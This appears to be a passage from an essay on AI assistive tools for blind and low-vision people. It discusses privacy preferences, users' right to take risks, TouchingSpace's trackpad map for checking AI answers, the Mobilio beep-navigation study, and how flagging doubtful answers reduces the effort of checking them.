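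People also differ in how much they value privacy. Silverman and colleagues found that 36% of disabled participants put protecting their privacy ahead of the independence and efficiency that AI offers. Requiring everyone to do without human readers, or requiring everyone to use them, would suit these people badly.

Sometimes nobody is available to ask, or the user has already asked the same neighbour three times this week. Each request may be small, but a person who has to arrange help to read her own post has lost some independence. That loss belongs in *c*, although it is hard to express in minutes.

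A blind person who refuses an imperfect aid still risks injury. In one survey of more than 300 blind and visually impaired people, cited in *Efficacy of electronic travel aids*, 13% said they injured their heads at least once a month, and 7% said they fell at least that often. An assistant that warned of half the head-height brackets a cane misses would prevent some injuries, as long as the user didn't walk faster because of it. *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* found that blind students moved faster and had fewer collisions with audio glasses and a cane than with a cane alone.

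AppleVis' *An Answer-Shaped Object* argues that an answer's usefulness matters as much as its truth. Its example is a blind person asking an AI about the view from the Eiffel Tower. The model builds its answer from other people's descriptions, and the person asking can't compare it with the view. The argument is good for descriptions that people enjoy but don't act on, where *L* is close to zero, but poor for a description of a tablet someone is about to swallow, because a false answer could harm them.

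Blind adults are also entitled to take risks. Sighted people cross against the lights and take tablets without reading the leaflet, and nobody expects them to get a second opinion first. If the woman at the station would rather walk into the wrong toilet now and then than keep asking strangers, that is her decision. Two limits seem fair. She needs honest information about how often the assistant is wrong, because otherwise she hasn't chosen the risk she is taking. She is also less free to accept risks for someone else, such as when she measures out her child's medicine.

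### A map that a finger can check

If checking took less effort, people would have less need to choose between caution and convenience. TouchingSpace, an experimental program for Mac laptops, makes one kind of check very easy. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers developed it with a blind co-designer in their seventies, who had tried Google's Gemini Live on a campus they knew well and "got totally disoriented". When the researchers traced the campus on the co-designer's palm, it overturned the mental map the co-designer had held for years.

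The program takes public map data for the area within 400 metres of a chosen place and gives each building or street a fixed position on the laptop's trackpad. A hum gets louder as the user's finger moves towards one, and when the finger crosses its edge, the trackpad vibrates and a voice says its name. The user can hold down a key at any time to ask an AI model a question.

Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried it, and eight used a finger to check something the AI had told them. One heard that a market lay to the east, then swept a finger east across the trackpad until they heard the market named. This kind of check takes a few seconds and doesn't require another person, so it is worth doing even when little is at stake.

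Users can check only some answers with a finger on the map, though. Thirteen of the 14 participants asked about things such as opening hours, menus or prices, which have no position on the map. One rejected the AI's answer about a restaurant because he had eaten there, but a newcomer couldn't have done so. Before the study, the researchers asked the AI spoken questions and checked 393 of its answers against the map. It got 83% right overall, and at least 95% of those about direction and distance from the finger. These scores don't show how accurate it is about menus.

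A finger check on the trackpad can catch mistakes in the AI's reasoning, but it also can't expose a mistake in the map data. The AI and the trackpad use the same data, so if it puts a pharmacy on the wrong corner, the AI will give the wrong direction and the finger check will seem to confirm it.

Participants mostly saw the program as something to use at home before a trip, when there is plenty of time to check. One had thought a pharmacy was in another town and learned that it was a five-minute walk from a centre she regularly visited. Liu and colleagues didn't follow anyone on an actual trip, so they don't know whether people who used the map got lost less often. One participant pointed out that a street version would have to leave a hand free for the cane and the ears free to hear traffic.

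### Beeps and a cane

Mobilio, the Harvard app that directs people with beeps, is meant for use on the street. The user wears the phone on the chest, listens through open-ear headphones and carries a cane. A model trained on pictures from a pedestrian's position finds the walkable path, and the beeps come from the side the user should steer towards. The app measures how accurately each person follows the beeps and adjusts the sound to suit them.

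Harvard SEAS reports that 14 volunteers walked an outdoor path and an indoor obstacle course with Mobilio and a cane, and again with Google Maps and a cane. With Mobilio, they finished the outdoor path about 13% faster than with Google Maps and touched obstacles indoors about 41% less. Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026) reports that they also needed about 72% fewer spoken corrections outdoors, but took about 17% longer on the obstacle course.

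Those extra seconds make the 41% harder to interpret, because people who walk more slowly may hit fewer things with any aid. Google Maps doesn't detect obstacles, so the comparison shows that Mobilio is better than directions alone, not how it would compare with another obstacle detector. The participants also still needed some corrections, and on an ordinary street there would be nobody to give them.

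Harvard SEAS says that Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to the destination without major errors, but a human guide does more than that. If Mobilio misses a step and steers the user towards it, she can find the edge with her cane, so we can't tell from the test how safe the app would be without one. Nature Asia notes that the app still needs testing in more places, in different weather and over longer periods.

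Mobilio largely preserves the user's existing ways of checking its directions, though it adds no new ones. A beep takes much less time than a sentence, and with open-ear headphones she can still hear traffic.

### Interrupting for hazards and marking doubtful answers

*Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) reports on a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. According to the review, the major commercial systems don't interrupt themselves to warn of a hazard, and they don't indicate how reliable each answer is. The review proposes a framework in which how the person and device work together would depend on the task.

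An AI assistant that could interrupt to warn of a hazard would be a little more like a sighted guide, who stops for one even in mid-sentence. Duke University's *AI-Powered Hazard Detection for the Visually Impaired* (2026) project is building a similar system, in which camera glasses send pictures to a model on the user's phone. The model flags obstacles and fast-approaching objects.

Marking doubtful answers would help with the shirt and the tablet. A designer could instead make users stop and think before accepting any answer, but Liu and colleagues cite research in which the designs that best reduced overreliance were also the least popular. Marking only the doubtful answers would take users less effort.

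Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of an assistant's 100 descriptions are wrong, and that it marks 20 as doubtful, including eight of the wrong ones. At three minutes per check, a user who checks only those 20 spends one hour instead of the five needed to check all 100. Two of the 80 unmarked descriptions are still wrong, or one in 40. That error rate is low enough for choosing a shirt, where checking is worthwhile only if more than one description in six is wrong, but she should still ask her neighbour to check her tablets.
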